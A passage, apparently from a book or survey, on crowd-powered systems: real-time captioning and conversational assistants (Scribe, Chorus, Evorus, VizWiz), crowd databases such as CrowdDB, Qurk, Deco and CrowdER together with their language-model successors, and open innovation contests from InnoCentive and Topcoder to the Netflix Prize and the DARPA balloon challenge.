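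Scribe then merges the fragments. If one worker types "open the" and another "the java file", the shared word "the" shows where the fragments overlap. The software links matching words into a graph and chooses the most likely path through it, using statistics on which words usually follow one another. Several workers rarely make the same typing error, so the majority spelling usually corrects it.

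Twenty local participants captioned four five-minute clips from university lectures. The main measure was *coverage*, the share of spoken words that appeared in the captions within ten seconds.

| Captions from | Coverage | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One participant | 29% | not given |
| Speech recognition | 32% | not given |
| Scribe, merging ten participants | 74% | 2.9 s |
| Professional stenographer | 88.5% | 4.4 s |

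Lasecki and colleagues say that ten workers can cover 93.2% of the speech, which would be more than the stenographer covered. That figure counts every word that at least one worker typed, including the many that Scribe lost when merging their typing into captions. With settings that balanced coverage against accuracy, Scribe's word error rate was 45%, compared with 11% for the stenographer and 63% for speech recognition.

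On Mechanical Turk, 18 workers together typed 78% of the words in the same clips for about $36 an hour. This was cheaper than a stenographer, but the captions would have been much harder to follow.

Lasecki and colleagues expected speech recognition to supplement the crowd and perhaps replace it. Speech recognition tended to substitute words that sounded alike, while people substituted words with similar meanings. A word produced by both a person and a program was therefore more likely to be right than one produced by two people. Adding speech recognition to one person's captions raised the possible coverage from 28.5% to 55.3%, but adding it to ten people's captions made little difference.

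### One conversation, many speakers

Chorus let a user chat with a crowd as if it were a single assistant. Workers saw the conversation, proposed replies and voted on one another's proposals. In the original version, a reply went to the user once more than half of the connected workers supported it. According to Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues in *Chorus* (2013), workers earned three cents for a successful proposal and one cent for voting for it, so they had a reason to write good replies and to recognise them.

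Workers came and went during a conversation, and newcomers didn't know what the user had already said. Chorus therefore listed important facts beside the chat, such as how much the user usually spent on presents. Workers initially maintained the list while chatting, but this was too much to do at once, so Lasecki and colleagues had a separate group maintain it.

The Chorus study involved 100 workers and 12 users, who followed scripts such as asking for an unusual dinner date. Voting raised the share of messages that stayed on topic from 88% to 96%. The crowd fully answered 93% of the users' questions and met the user's goal in all 24 sessions. A worker acting alone failed in four of 12 sessions, either by not responding or by taking more than half an hour. The crowd was also faster. Its replies that had passed a vote took 50 seconds on average, compared with 103 seconds for one worker. Several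 people could search the web at once, and someone might already know the answer.

### Chorus in public

Chorus opened to the public through Google Hangouts in May 2016. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2017) describes its first month, in which 59 people held 320 conversations. Users asked what luggage they could take on a flight, wanted ideas for a daughter's present and had a paragraph proofread. Some discussed relationship problems.

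The title refers to a question that users heard too often. Each worker decided separately whether a conversation was over, so several would ask the same closing question, and one user asked why they kept doing it. Workers also contradicted one another about who they were. When asked where it was, Chorus told one user the United Kingdom and another Florida. When someone asked who should be the Democratic nominee for president, the replies named both Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton. Workers could vote on whether a suggestion was useful, but the question of where Chorus lived had no right answer.

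Voting also depended on having enough workers. To keep replies fast, Chorus let workers answer without approval when only one or two were present. One user who asked how to back up a database received a comedy video and an insult. Nobody voted on the list of facts in this version, and one worker filled it with 50 copies of the letter "a" and 30 of "d".

Open recruitment also put users' privacy at risk. One worker falsely told a user that Chorus needed to verify the user's real name. Workers also saw records of earlier conversations with the same user, which helped them keep track of what the user wanted but showed strangers more personal information.

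Users could mistreat workers too. One user, apparently believing that Chorus was a machine, sent sexual content, hate speech and threats for almost three sessions, then apologised after realising that people were reading the messages. The design had encouraged this mistake by presenting many people as one assistant.

Huang and colleagues calculated that keeping ten workers on call all day would cost $115.20. Instead, they offered ten places whenever a conversation began, and if the conversation ended early, they turned any unclaimed places into short retainers. After the first week, the first reply took 72 seconds on average. They give the cost as $28.90 a day, excluding bonuses. With bonuses, a conversation cost $5.05, or about $52 a day. Since the average conversation lasted less than 11 minutes, an hour of help cost about $28. A later version reduced the cost to $2.29 per conversation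 but took 110 seconds to give its first reply.

VizWiz made a similar compromise. Huang and colleagues report that, to save money, its public version had longer waits and collected fewer answers per question, leaving users to judge whether an answer was plausible. It answered more than 100,000 questions for thousands of blind people. The questions were easier to handle than conversations because each was self-contained.

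### From crowds to AI assistants

*On Automating Conversations* (2019) reports that more than 420 people used Chorus in over 2,200 sessions over two years. During this time its builders tried to gradually replace the workers with a system called Evorus. In Evorus, chatbots and a store of old replies proposed responses alongside the workers, and a program learned to vote on them. *Evorus* (2018), by Huang, Chang and Bigham, argues that this lets software make mistakes safely, because people can still reject a bad reply. The design also gave users a working assistant from the first day, while the system collected data for later automation.

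Evorus replaced only a small part of the human work. Huang's lecture *Crowd-Powered Conversational Assistant* (2020) reports that in a five-month trial with 80 users, four chatbots and a voting program, the system chose automated replies 12.4% of the time and needed 13.8% fewer human votes. Meanwhile, Facebook tried a similar assistant, M, with trained employees instead of a crowd, and closed it in 2018.

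Large language models then replaced the whole crowd. A model such as the one behind ChatGPT writes every reply from the same record of the conversation, so it needs no vote to choose between workers' replies and no list of facts for newcomers. It also replies within seconds at any hour, without paying workers to wait on call.

VizWiz contributed more directly to later software through a dataset published in 2018, which contained over 31,000 of its users' photographs, each with a spoken question and ten crowd answers. Earlier collections mostly paired clear photographs taken by sighted people with questions invented by paid workers. The VizWiz photographs were often blurred or badly framed, and some questions couldn't be answered from the picture, so programs also had to learn to recognize those questions.

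Be My Eyes connected each blind user to a single volunteer over live video instead of to a paid crowd. It attracted millions of volunteers, far more than it had blind users, although Huang and colleagues had doubted that volunteers would be practical more generally. In the queueing model's terms, it had an enormous pool and paid nothing for waiting. The volunteer could also ask the user to move the camera, which participants in the VizWiz trial had wanted.

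In 2023, Be My Eyes added an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that describes photographs and answers follow-up questions. Users can still call a volunteer. General-purpose assistants soon offered similar help, and in 2025 Google let anyone with an Android phone or iPhone talk to its Gemini assistant about live video from the camera.

VizWiz was both a product and a prototype. Bigham and colleagues wrote in 2010 that human answers would let them find out what blind people wanted before trying to automate it. ROC HCI, the University of Rochester laboratory that built VizWiz, presented people as a backup for fast but unreliable software. Chorus also served real users, but few would have paid what it cost. Adrenaline, Legion and Scribe were mainly demonstrations that a crowd could work quickly enough.

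As prototypes, the systems were better at showing what people would ask an assistant for than how to build one. Users wanted to phrase questions naturally, send photographs even if they were poor, and ask follow-ups, as they now do with AI assistants. But retainers, leader elections and caption merging solved problems that a single model does not have, because they came from using many people who were slow to arrive and might leave at any time.

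One advantage of a crowd was that disagreement among workers warned users that an answer might be wrong. When a VizWiz user asked what temperature an oven was set to, workers answered 425, 400 and 450 degrees, and one added that the picture was hard to see. This didn't settle the temperature, but it gave the user reason not to trust any of the figures. An AI assistant that gives a single confident answer provides no such warning, and a blind user can't look at the dial to check it.

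## Databases that ask people

A relational database keeps facts in tables, and programmers usually query it in a language called SQL. A query for IBM's market value returns nothing if the table of companies has no row for IBM, or if the row is under the name "International Business Machines". Other questions need judgment, such as which photographs in two collections show the same person. No ordinary query can answer that, though most people could by looking.

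Around 2011, three groups of researchers built databases that sent such questions to Mechanical Turk. They added *human operators*, which are query steps, such as filters, sorts and joins, that people carry out. Programmers could already write such steps by hand with TurKit, but they had to decide what to ask and how to handle conflicting answers. In *Answering Queries using Humans, Algorithms and Databases*, Parameswaran and Polyzotis argued for a *declarative* approach, in which the programmer describes the result and the system determines how to get it, as SQL had long allowed for stored data.

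### CrowdDB, Qurk and Deco

*CrowdDB* (2011), by Franklin, Kossmann and colleagues, describes a database in which the programmer marks a column or a whole table with the word CROWD. For example, a table of university departments might have a CROWD column for web addresses. The first time a query needs a missing address, CrowdDB generates a form, posts it on Mechanical Turk and stores the majority answer, so later queries can read it for free. Programmers can also use a special equals sign to ask workers whether two values mean the same thing. When Franklin and colleagues tested this operator on four company names such as "Big Blue", the majority of three workers chose the right company each time, but only one vote was unanimous.

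Qurk, from MIT, let programmers define their own questions and use them in SQL queries. A query could select all images for which "isFlower" was true, and the definition of "isFlower" contained the text and buttons to show workers. In *Crowdsourced Databases*, Marcus, Wu and colleagues (2011) gave the example of matching photographs of earthquake survivors with pictures families had sent of missing relatives. They proposed that users set a maximum cost, a maximum wait and the number of workers who must agree.

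Deco keeps workers' raw answers and cleans them up only when a query needs them. Its *resolution rules* specify how, for example by averaging a restaurant's ratings but taking the most common answer for its city. Its *fetch rules* specify which questions Deco may send to workers. A question can give a restaurant and request its cuisine, or give a cuisine and request a restaurant that serves it.

The choice of fetch rules greatly affected cost. In *Deco*, Parameswaran, Park and colleagues asked for eight Spanish-speaking countries and their capitals, at five cents an answer.

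| Questions that Deco could ask | Answers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any country; what is its language; what is its capital | about 240 | $12.05 | 2 hours |
| Name a country with this language; what is its language; what is its capital | 46 | $2.30 | 15 min |
| Name a country with this language and its capital; what are this country's language and capital | 27 | $1.35 | 10.5 min |

With the first set of questions, Deco paid for the languages of 64 countries and then discarded most of them. The final answers were correct in every case, except for a misspelling of "Dominican Republic".

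### When the table has no end

An ordinary database relies on the *closed-world assumption* that anything missing from its tables is false or does not exist. A count of the rows in a table therefore has one right answer. Once the system can ask people for more rows, there may always be another one. For example, a request for every company in California interested in green technology has no obvious point at which the system should stop paying people for more answers.

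CrowdDB's remedy was to let the programmer limit the number of rows, and it warned them if a query could go on for ever. Deco's users instead asked for at least a certain number. Neither method shows how much is still missing. Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012), in *Getting It All from the Crowd*, borrowed a solution from biologists, who estimate how many species live on an island from the animals they have trapped so far. If many species have turned up only once, others have probably escaped notice. One of the formulas is:

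estimated total = *c* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Here *c* is the number of different items seen so far, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose 200 answers to "Name an ice cream flavour" have produced 60 flavours, 12 of them once and 9 twice. The estimate is 60 + 144/18 = 68. The share of answers that were one-offs, 12/200 or 6%, also estimates the chance that the next answer will be new. At a cent an answer, the next new flavour should cost about 17 cents, and the user can decide whether to pay that.

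Methods for estimating animal populations from trapping can fail with crowd workers. When Trushkowsky and colleagues asked workers to name members of the United Nations, the answers often came in alphabetical order, presumably because workers were copying a list. If five workers each copied the first 60 names from the same list, every country named would appear five times. A method that uses the number of answers seen only once to estimate how many are missing would then suggest that the table was complete, even though it lacked more than 130 countries. The researchers developed corrections for shared lists and for workers who supplied far more answers than everyone else.

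### Filters and sorts

A filter asks a yes-or-no question about each item, like the dog question. With two filters, the order affects how many questions workers must answer. Suppose 3,000 of the picture library's 10,000 photographs show a dog and 6,000 were taken outdoors. Finding outdoor pictures of dogs takes 13,000 questions if workers look for dogs first, but 16,000 if they check the setting first. The library could also put both questions on one page and post 10,000 tasks, each a little longer. How many answers to buy for each item is a separate choice, which Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues treated as a formal optimisation problem in *CrowdScreen*.

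Sorting is harder because people's preferences can form a cycle. One worker may rank A above B and B above C, while another ranks C above A. Quicksort skips comparisons that are redundant only if there are no cycles, so it gave unpredictable results when Marcus, Wu and colleagues tried it for *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011). In Qurk, they instead had workers compare every pair and ranked the items by number of wins. Forty items make 780 pairs, but a worker who orders five items compares ten pairs at once, so 78 tasks are enough, each done by about five workers.

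Asking workers to rate each item from 1 to 7 is much cheaper than asking them to compare items. With five items to a page, 40 items need only eight tasks. Marcus and colleagues tried both methods on 40 squares of different sizes. Comparisons produced a perfect order. Ratings produced an order with a rank correlation of 0.78 with the true one, so roughly 89% of pairs were in the right order. They then combined the methods, using ratings for a rough order and comparisons to correct groups of five. Fewer than 30 extra tasks raised the correlation above 0.95, and the order became perfect at about half the cost of comparing everything.

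The squares had a correct order, but many things people want to sort don't. Marcus and colleagues also asked workers to rank animals by size, by how dangerous they were and, as a deliberately meaningless question, by how much they belonged on Saturn. Agreement fell as the questions became vaguer, but it was better than chance even on the Saturn question, where workers consistently judged the Komodo dragon well suited to the planet. Low agreement therefore suggests that a question is too vague to sort by, but workers can also partly agree on a question that has no answer.

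### Matching two lists

A *join* matches the rows of one table with the rows of another, and it is the most expensive of these operators because the number of pairs grows so quickly. Suppose the library has 100 portraits of known people and 100 press photographs, and wants to find every match. That makes 10,000 pairs. At one cent an answer and five answers a pair, leaving out Amazon's fee, the costs are:

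| Method | Tasks | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per task | 10,000 | $500 | Many false matches |
| Ten pairs per task | 1,000 | $50 | Workers skim and miss matches |
| Software leaves 300 pairs, one per task | 300 | $15 | Software discards true matches |
| Software leaves 300 pairs, ten per task | 30 | $1.50 | Both kinds of missed match |

Asking workers about all 10,000 pairs is the most expensive method, but not the most accurate. If each person appears once in each collection, only 100 of the pairs are true matches. Five workers who are each right 80% of the time will reach the wrong majority on about 6% of pairs, which would produce about 570 false matches among the 9,900 pairs that don't match. If software removes most of those pairs first, workers have far fewer chances to make this mistake, though the remaining pairs will be harder to judge because the software has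 removed the easy ones.

Marcus and colleagues measured the effect of batching with 30 portraits of celebrities and 30 photographs from the 2011 Oscars. Five answers on each of the 900 pairs cost $67.50, including Amazon's fee. Batches of up to ten pairs cut this by up to a factor of ten. False matches stayed rare, but workers missed more true ones. On single-pair tasks, the average worker recognised 78% of the matches, and a majority vote of ten workers found 93%. When workers had to link matching faces in two columns of three, the average worker found only 53%, and a majority vote did about as badly.

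Weighting the votes by each worker's estimated reliability recovered most of this loss, probably because the large batches had attracted people who clicked through them quickly. With weighted votes, most batch designs missed one to five more of the 30 matches than single pairs did. The researchers call the effect relatively minor, but five matches are a sixth of the total, which would matter to someone looking for a missing relative. Columns of two faces did as well as single pairs at a quarter of the cost.

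Workers noticed that the savings came from their pay, which stayed at one cent a task however many pairs the task contained. One worker, who had earlier vouched for the researchers on a forum, listed them in the forum's "Hall of Shame" after finding five pairs in a task that used to contain one.

The other saving came from asking about features first. Workers recorded the gender, hair colour and skin colour of the person in each of the 60 pictures, and Qurk then had workers compare only the pairs that matched on all three. In one trial, these 60 short tasks avoided 592 comparisons, cut the total cost to $27.52 and lost one true match. Hair colour caused every lost match across the trials, because celebrities dye their hair and workers disagreed about blond and white. Without that question, the same trial would have cost $34.35 and lost no matches. Workers agreed much less on hair colour than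 on gender, so the system could have detected the problem from a small sample.

Marcus and colleagues calculated a final cost of $2.70 for combining the feature questions with batches of ten. They didn't run the combination, so nobody measured how many matches it would have missed.

### CrowdER and the machine filter

*CrowdER* (Wang, Kraska and colleagues, 2012) uses software and crowd workers for *entity resolution*, the problem of finding different records that refer to the same thing, such as Amazon's duplicate listings for can openers. The software first scores each pair of records by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "iPad Two 16GB WiFi White" and "iPad 2nd generation 16GB WiFi White" share four of seven distinct words, so they score 0.57. Workers see only the pairs that score above a threshold.

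One test matched the catalogues of two electronics shops, which made 1,180,452 possible pairs with 1,097 true matches among them.

| Threshold | Pairs left for workers | True matches left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 637 | 30.5% |
| 0.3 | 3,154 | 73.4% |
| 0.2 | 8,315 | 92.2% |
| 0.1 | 37,641 | 99.4% |

Wang and colleagues chose 0.2. Their software then arranged the records in groups of up to ten, so that every remaining pair appeared in at least one group, and workers marked the duplicates in each group. This took 508 tasks. Three workers did each task at 2.5 cents apiece, including the fee, for a total of $38.10. Showing three workers every possible pair, one at a time, would have cost about $88,500.

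CrowdER did clearly better than two software methods, one of which had learned from 500 labelled pairs. On a list of restaurants, where software already did well, CrowdER only equalled the trained program and cost $8.40. Paying people was therefore worthwhile mainly where the wording of the records varied too much for software.

Workers could not recover the 86 matches that the filter had discarded. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would have recovered 79 of them, but required 2,033 tasks and raised the cost to about $152. The first 1,011 matches cost less than four cents each, while these 79 would have cost about $1.45 each. A hospital that merges patient records may find that worth paying to miss fewer matches, but a shop can tolerate a few duplicate pages.

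### Choosing a plan without reliable estimates

A *query optimiser* is the part of a database that chooses between possible plans for carrying out a query. In an ordinary database, all the plans return the same answer, so the optimiser only has to find the fastest. When people do some of the work, the plans also differ in price and in how many mistakes they produce, and improving one of these respects often worsens another. When Deco asked for each country's language and capital together instead of checking the language first, the wait fell from 15 minutes to nine. The cost hardly changed, but only because workers rarely named a country with the wrong language. With less accurate workers, Deco would have paid for the capitals of many countries that didn't match the query.

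The optimiser also needs an advance estimate of how many items each step will let through. One Qurk query looked for actors in 211 frames from a film, and the researchers added a question about how many people each frame showed. That question alone took 43 tasks, as many as the whole join took without it when workers saw a grid of five actors and five frames. Better batching and ratings had reduced the query from 1,116 tasks to 77, but without the extra question it would have taken 54.

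Time was even harder to predict. Franklin and colleagues found that larger groups of tasks attracted workers faster. The first result took about four minutes to arrive for a group of 25 tasks, but only seconds for a group of 400. In several of Qurk's joins, the last 5% of answers took half the total time, because few workers wanted the remaining tasks. A small number of people also did most of the work, so speed and accuracy could change when one of them logged off.

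Errors could go undetected. Franklin and colleagues tested two plans for finding the email addresses of 25 professors and the telephone numbers of their departments. The first plan, which asked about the professors and then separately about the departments, took 206 minutes, cost $0.99 and got one telephone number wrong. The second put everything on one form, took 173 minutes and cost $0.75. An optimiser based only on time and money would have chosen the single form, but every department number it produced was wrong, because workers had unanimously entered the professors' own numbers. Splitting the task improved the answers here because a separate department form made it clear whose number to enter.

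None of the three systems had an optimiser that could weigh all this. CrowdDB followed fixed rules, Qurk ran filters and joins in the order the programmer had written them, and Deco's designers left choosing plans automatically to future work.

### From workers to language models

CrowdDB, Qurk and Deco remained research prototypes, even though companies invested in crowd work. *Crowdsourced Data Management* (Marcus and Parameswaran, 2015) surveyed 13 companies that used it, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and found hundreds of engineers and tens of millions of dollars devoted to it. But a company with one large, steady job had little need for a general query language. Cost also limited how much data people could handle alone. *Active Learning for Crowd-Sourced Databases* (Mozafari, Sarkar and colleagues, 2012) put the practical limit at a few thousand items and proposed using people's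 answers to train software that would label the rest.

Entity matching lasted longest because software can dismiss nearly all the pairs, leaving few for people, and because businesses keep producing duplicates. *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (2019) describes several successors to CrowdER, including Corleone and Falcon. Corleone used the crowd to train a matching program. Falcon ran Corleone on many computers and did machine work while waiting for people. The survey warns that many of these methods treated workers as infallible and so amplified their mistakes. For example, if a system infers that A matches C because workers matched A with B and B with C, one wrong answer can merge two large groups of unrelated records.

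Language models then made human operators practical by doing the work in place of people. In *Revisiting Prompt Engineering via Declarative Crowdsourcing* (2024), Parameswaran, Shankar and colleagues proposed treating a language model like a crowd worker, cheap and capable but prone to error, and reusing the methods of the crowd databases. They tried this on sorting, entity resolution and filling in missing values, all of which CrowdDB or Qurk had given to people.

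Several systems followed in 2024, some from the same researchers. LOTUS, from Stanford and Berkeley, offers filters, joins and rankings that the user describes in plain English. A cheap model handles the clear cases and a stronger model handles the doubtful ones, much as CrowdER used its workers only for the likely matches. Palimpzest, whose designers include Franklin and Kraska of CrowdDB and Samuel Madden of Qurk, lets the user favour cost, speed or quality and then chooses the models and the plan. DocETL, by a group that includes Eugene Wu of Qurk and Parameswaran, processes long documents. It can split a document into pieces and attach surrounding text to each piece so that the model doesn't lose the context. By 2025 the database company Snowflake had added filters and joins run by language models to its SQL.

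Batching carried over to language models, since several items can share one prompt, but the model may overlook some of them, as crowd workers did. Designers still choose between ratings and comparisons, and use a cheap filter before an expensive join. Query optimisation became easier because a particular version of a model has a known price, answers within seconds and stays available. A system can therefore test several plans on a small sample and expect the results to hold for the rest of the data.

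Redundancy worked less well with models than with crowd workers, because five copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, whereas five workers could make different ones. Asking different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. A system can also ask the question in another form, for example by reversing the order of two items, and treat a changed answer as a sign that the answer is unreliable.

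## Open contests as an alternative to splitting the task

Crowd databases cut a job into questions small enough for any worker to answer. Some organisations instead publish a whole problem, let anyone try it and pay only for the best solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, call this *broadcast search*.

Their historical example is the British Parliament's 1714 offer of up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the judges, insisted that only an astronomical method could work. John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock.

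When a task is split up, the final result includes every contributor's piece. In an open contest, or broadcast search, the sponsor keeps one answer and discards the rest, but every entrant can see the whole problem. This difference matters most when nobody knows what kind of problem it is, because whoever splits a task has already decided how to approach it. If Newton had divided the longitude problem into subtasks, they would have been about the moon and stars, but John Harrison solved it with a clock.

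### The best of many attempts

Redundancy works best when most answers are close to right, but broadcast search can succeed even if nearly every attempt is poor. The table gives the expected quality of the entry the sponsor chooses, in standard deviations above the average attempt, assuming that attempts are independent and their quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Attempts | Perfect judge | Judge whose scores correlate 0.5 with true quality |
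|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Variety can matter more than average ability. Suppose ten specialists are one point better than outsiders on average, but vary only half as much because they had the same training. The expected quality of their best attempt is 1 + 0.5 × 1.54, or about 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100 outsiders.

The last column shows why a contest needs an easy and reliable way to recognise the best entry. Choosing from a thousand entries with the poor judge is hardly better than choosing from ten with a perfect judge. Harrison's judges could send a clock to sea and check the ship's position. A firm that invited a thousand essays on its strategy would have to read them all, and might still pick the wrong one.

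### InnoCentive and solvers from other fields

InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly in 2001, broadcast research problems for firms whose own scientists had usually tried and failed to solve them. The firm and InnoCentive's staff described each problem in two or three pages, which included the prize, the deadline and the criteria for a solution. Solvers couldn't see one another's entries, and the firm judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

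Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 of these problems, from 26 firms, with an average prize of about $30,000. On average, 241 people opened the full statement of a problem and ten submitted a solution. The firms paid for solutions to 49 problems, or 30%. That is a good result for problems that a laboratory had failed to solve, although firms may have chosen to broadcast the ones they thought outsiders could solve.

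In one case, a firm's toxicologists and outside specialists could not explain a pathology they had observed in a research programme. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in crystallography. To see whether this was typical, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions, asking them to rate the problem from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point on this scale raised the estimated chance of winning by 3.3% (apparently percentage points).

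The finding is weaker than its fame suggests. Only 39 of the 320 people in the sample had won, and the simple correlation between distance and winning was 0.09, which could be due to chance. The effect became statistically significant only after adjustments for factors such as hours worked. The average distance rating was 2.9, so most solvers were working fairly close to their own fields. People who knew nothing relevant presumably didn't enter, and the firms had probably already tried the obvious methods from inside the field. The result therefore supports showing a stubborn problem to people in neighbouring fields, but it doesn't show that outsiders are generally better than specialists.

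Jeppesen and Lakhani also found that women were more likely to win, and suggested that exclusion from the scientific establishment had given them fresh perspectives. But the sample included only seven winning women. Among everyone who submitted a solution, 9 of 113 women (8%) and 50 of 880 men (6%) won, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their entry at least partly on an existing solution, their own or someone else's. In these cases the contest was more a way to find somebody who already had most of a solution than a way to produce a new idea.

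### More rivals, less effort

Adding entrants also gives each one less reason to try hard, because each has less chance of winning. In some economic models, the ideal contest has only two competitors. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, combined this loss of effort and the benefit of extra attempts in one model, in which whether open or restricted entry is better depends on the problem.

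In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tested the trade-off with data from Topcoder, a company that runs programming contests. In its regular algorithm contests, members had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their programs for correctness and speed of submission. Topcoder divided the entrants into "rooms" of up to 20 people who competed against each other. Some entrants did not show up, so the number of rivals varied, more or less by chance, between rooms working on the same problem.

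Across 9,661 combinations of room and problem, each additional rival lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The winning score fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The effect on the winner depended on the type of problem:

| Effect of one more rival | Average score | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one area, such as geometry | −8.1 | −5.5 |
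| Problems that combine several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Problems that combined areas had no standard method, so it was harder to predict who would do best and extra attempts were worth more. This agrees with the expected-maximum argument, but nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people. Even if nobody reduced their effort, going from 15 to 20 independent attempts would raise the expected maximum only from 1.74 to 1.87 standard deviations. The study therefore provides little evidence about contests with thousands of entrants or months of work.

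*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects a mistake in Terwiesch and Xu's theory and shows that highly expert solvers may work harder when more rivals enter, because they then have to beat a better runner-up. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) later found this pattern on Topcoder, where most competitors did worse against more rivals but the most skilled did better.

### Immune genes without the biology

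Topcoder also provided one of the clearest successes for broadcast search. Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues wanted faster software for analysing the genes of immune cells (*Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, 2013). Each cell assembles its antibody gene from short segments, adding and deleting letters at the joins, and further mutations change the result. The software must identify which segments a finished gene came from.

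The researchers removed all the biology from the problem. They told entrants that each of 100,000 strings consisted of three shorter strings, one from each of the sets A, B and C, with some errors, and asked for a program that identified the three originals. They built three sets of test data. Entrants could see the first set and received scores on the second during the contest. The organisers kept the third for the final ranking, so that nobody could win by tuning a program to the known examples.

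The contest lasted two weeks and had a prize pool of $6,000. Of 733 participants, 122 submitted programs, and none of them was a computational biologist. The table compares the results with MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health, and idAb, which one of the researchers had written for this exact task.

| Program | Accuracy | Time for a million sequences |
|---|---|---|
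| MegaBLAST | 72% | 15,623 s |
| idAb | 77% | 2,845 s |
| Best contest entries | 80% (eight entries) | 16 s (three fastest) |

An accuracy of 80% was close to the maximum, because mutation had destroyed the evidence in the remaining sequences. Sixteen entries were more accurate than idAb. The test sequences were computer-generated, but they followed the mutation rates of real antibody genes, and the gain in speed is too large to be an artefact of the test. *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* reports three later contests whose entries also beat established algorithms, so the first result wasn't just luck.

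### The Netflix Prize

On October 2, 2006, the film-rental company Netflix released a large collection of customers' ratings and offered $1 million for a better way to predict them, as *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge (2012)* recounts. The winner had to reduce the error of Netflix's own system by 10%.

According to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, entrants had to predict another 2.8 million ratings, for which they saw only the customer, the film and the date. They could upload predictions once a day. Netflix had secretly divided the ratings into a "quiz" set, which determined the public ranking, and a "test" set, which determined the winner. It scored both by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual star ratings. Netflix's system had an error of 0.9525 on the test set, so the target was about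 0.857.

Teams found that they could do better by combining their models. Suppose two models each have an error of 0.88, an improvement of 7.6%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The error of their average is:

0.88 × √((1 + 0.9)/2) ≈ 0.858

This is an improvement of almost 10%, even though the models make nearly the same mistakes. Leading teams therefore merged. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, an alliance of three earlier teams, won the Netflix Prize in 2009 with a blend of hundreds of models. Another alliance, The Ensemble, had the same error to four decimal places but lost because it submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

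The contest began as broadcast search and ended with aggregation. Aggregation was possible because film ratings are numbers and can be averaged, whereas two designs for a clock would be harder to combine.

Netflix never used the winning blend. FlowingData (2012) quotes the company's explanation that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix did use two simpler algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest. Entries were scored only on prediction error, so entrants had no reason to keep their systems simple enough for Netflix to use.

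### Ten red balloons

The DARPA Network Challenge is hard to classify as either an open contest or a split task. On December 5, 2009, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT found them in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

DARPA broadcast the whole problem, and some 4,000 teams entered. Each team could easily divide the task, since finding a balloon in Florida didn't depend on finding one in Oregon. But nobody knew who would pass a balloon that day, so the MIT team couldn't assign the work to the right people and instead paid others to find those who would.

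Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, describe the payment rule. The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder received half of this, the person who had recruited the finder received half as much as the finder, and so on up the chain. A person *j* steps above the finder therefore received:

$4,000 / 2^(*j* + 1)

Suppose Ana joins through the team's website and recruits Ben, Ben recruits Chloe, and Chloe finds a balloon. Chloe gets $2,000, Ben $1,000 and Ana $500, which leaves $500 unspent. The payments never total more than $4,000, however long the chain is.

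If only finders earned money, Ben would have a reason to keep quiet, because Chloe might see a balloon before he did. Because recruiters also earn money, he can benefit from a balloon found on the other side of the country. Chloe has no reason to join directly instead of through Ben, because the finder's share is the same either way. She could cheat by inventing a recruit and reporting the balloon in that name, earning $3,000 instead of $2,000. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case of this, but the contest was short.

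The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours before the balloons went up. They formed 845 recruitment trees, each starting with someone who had joined without a recruiter and growing by an average of about four more people. Each member recruited an average of 0.8 others. Because this is less than one, the trees would eventually have stopped growing without new arrivals from publicity. The rate was still far higher than the 0.26 in an earlier newsletter campaign that also rewarded recommendations, though part of the difference may be that a nationwide balloon hunt is more exciting than a newsletter.

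The payment rule was probably not essential. Scientific American reports that a Georgia Tech Research Institute team, which had promised the prize to charity, found nine balloons in nearly the same time. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles (2019)* describes an innovation contest that later used the rule to reach people with good ideas through acquaintances who had no good ideas themselves.

Many of the balloon reports were false. One team traced a cluster of sightings around the Great Lakes to a single internet address in Erie, Pennsylvania. According to *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020), the MIT team checked photographs by hand and compared the location of each reporter's internet address with the balloon's reported location.

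False reports waste only the time needed to check them, but a saboteur can do more damage when people share the work. In DARPA's 2011 Shredder Challenge, teams had to reassemble shredded documents. A former member of the MIT team led a group that let a crowd work on the puzzles together, and attackers repeatedly wrecked what others had assembled. The group did better than any other crowd but never finished. In a contest with separate entries, a malicious entrant can submit a useless solution but can't spoil anyone else's.

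### Unpaid work and preparation

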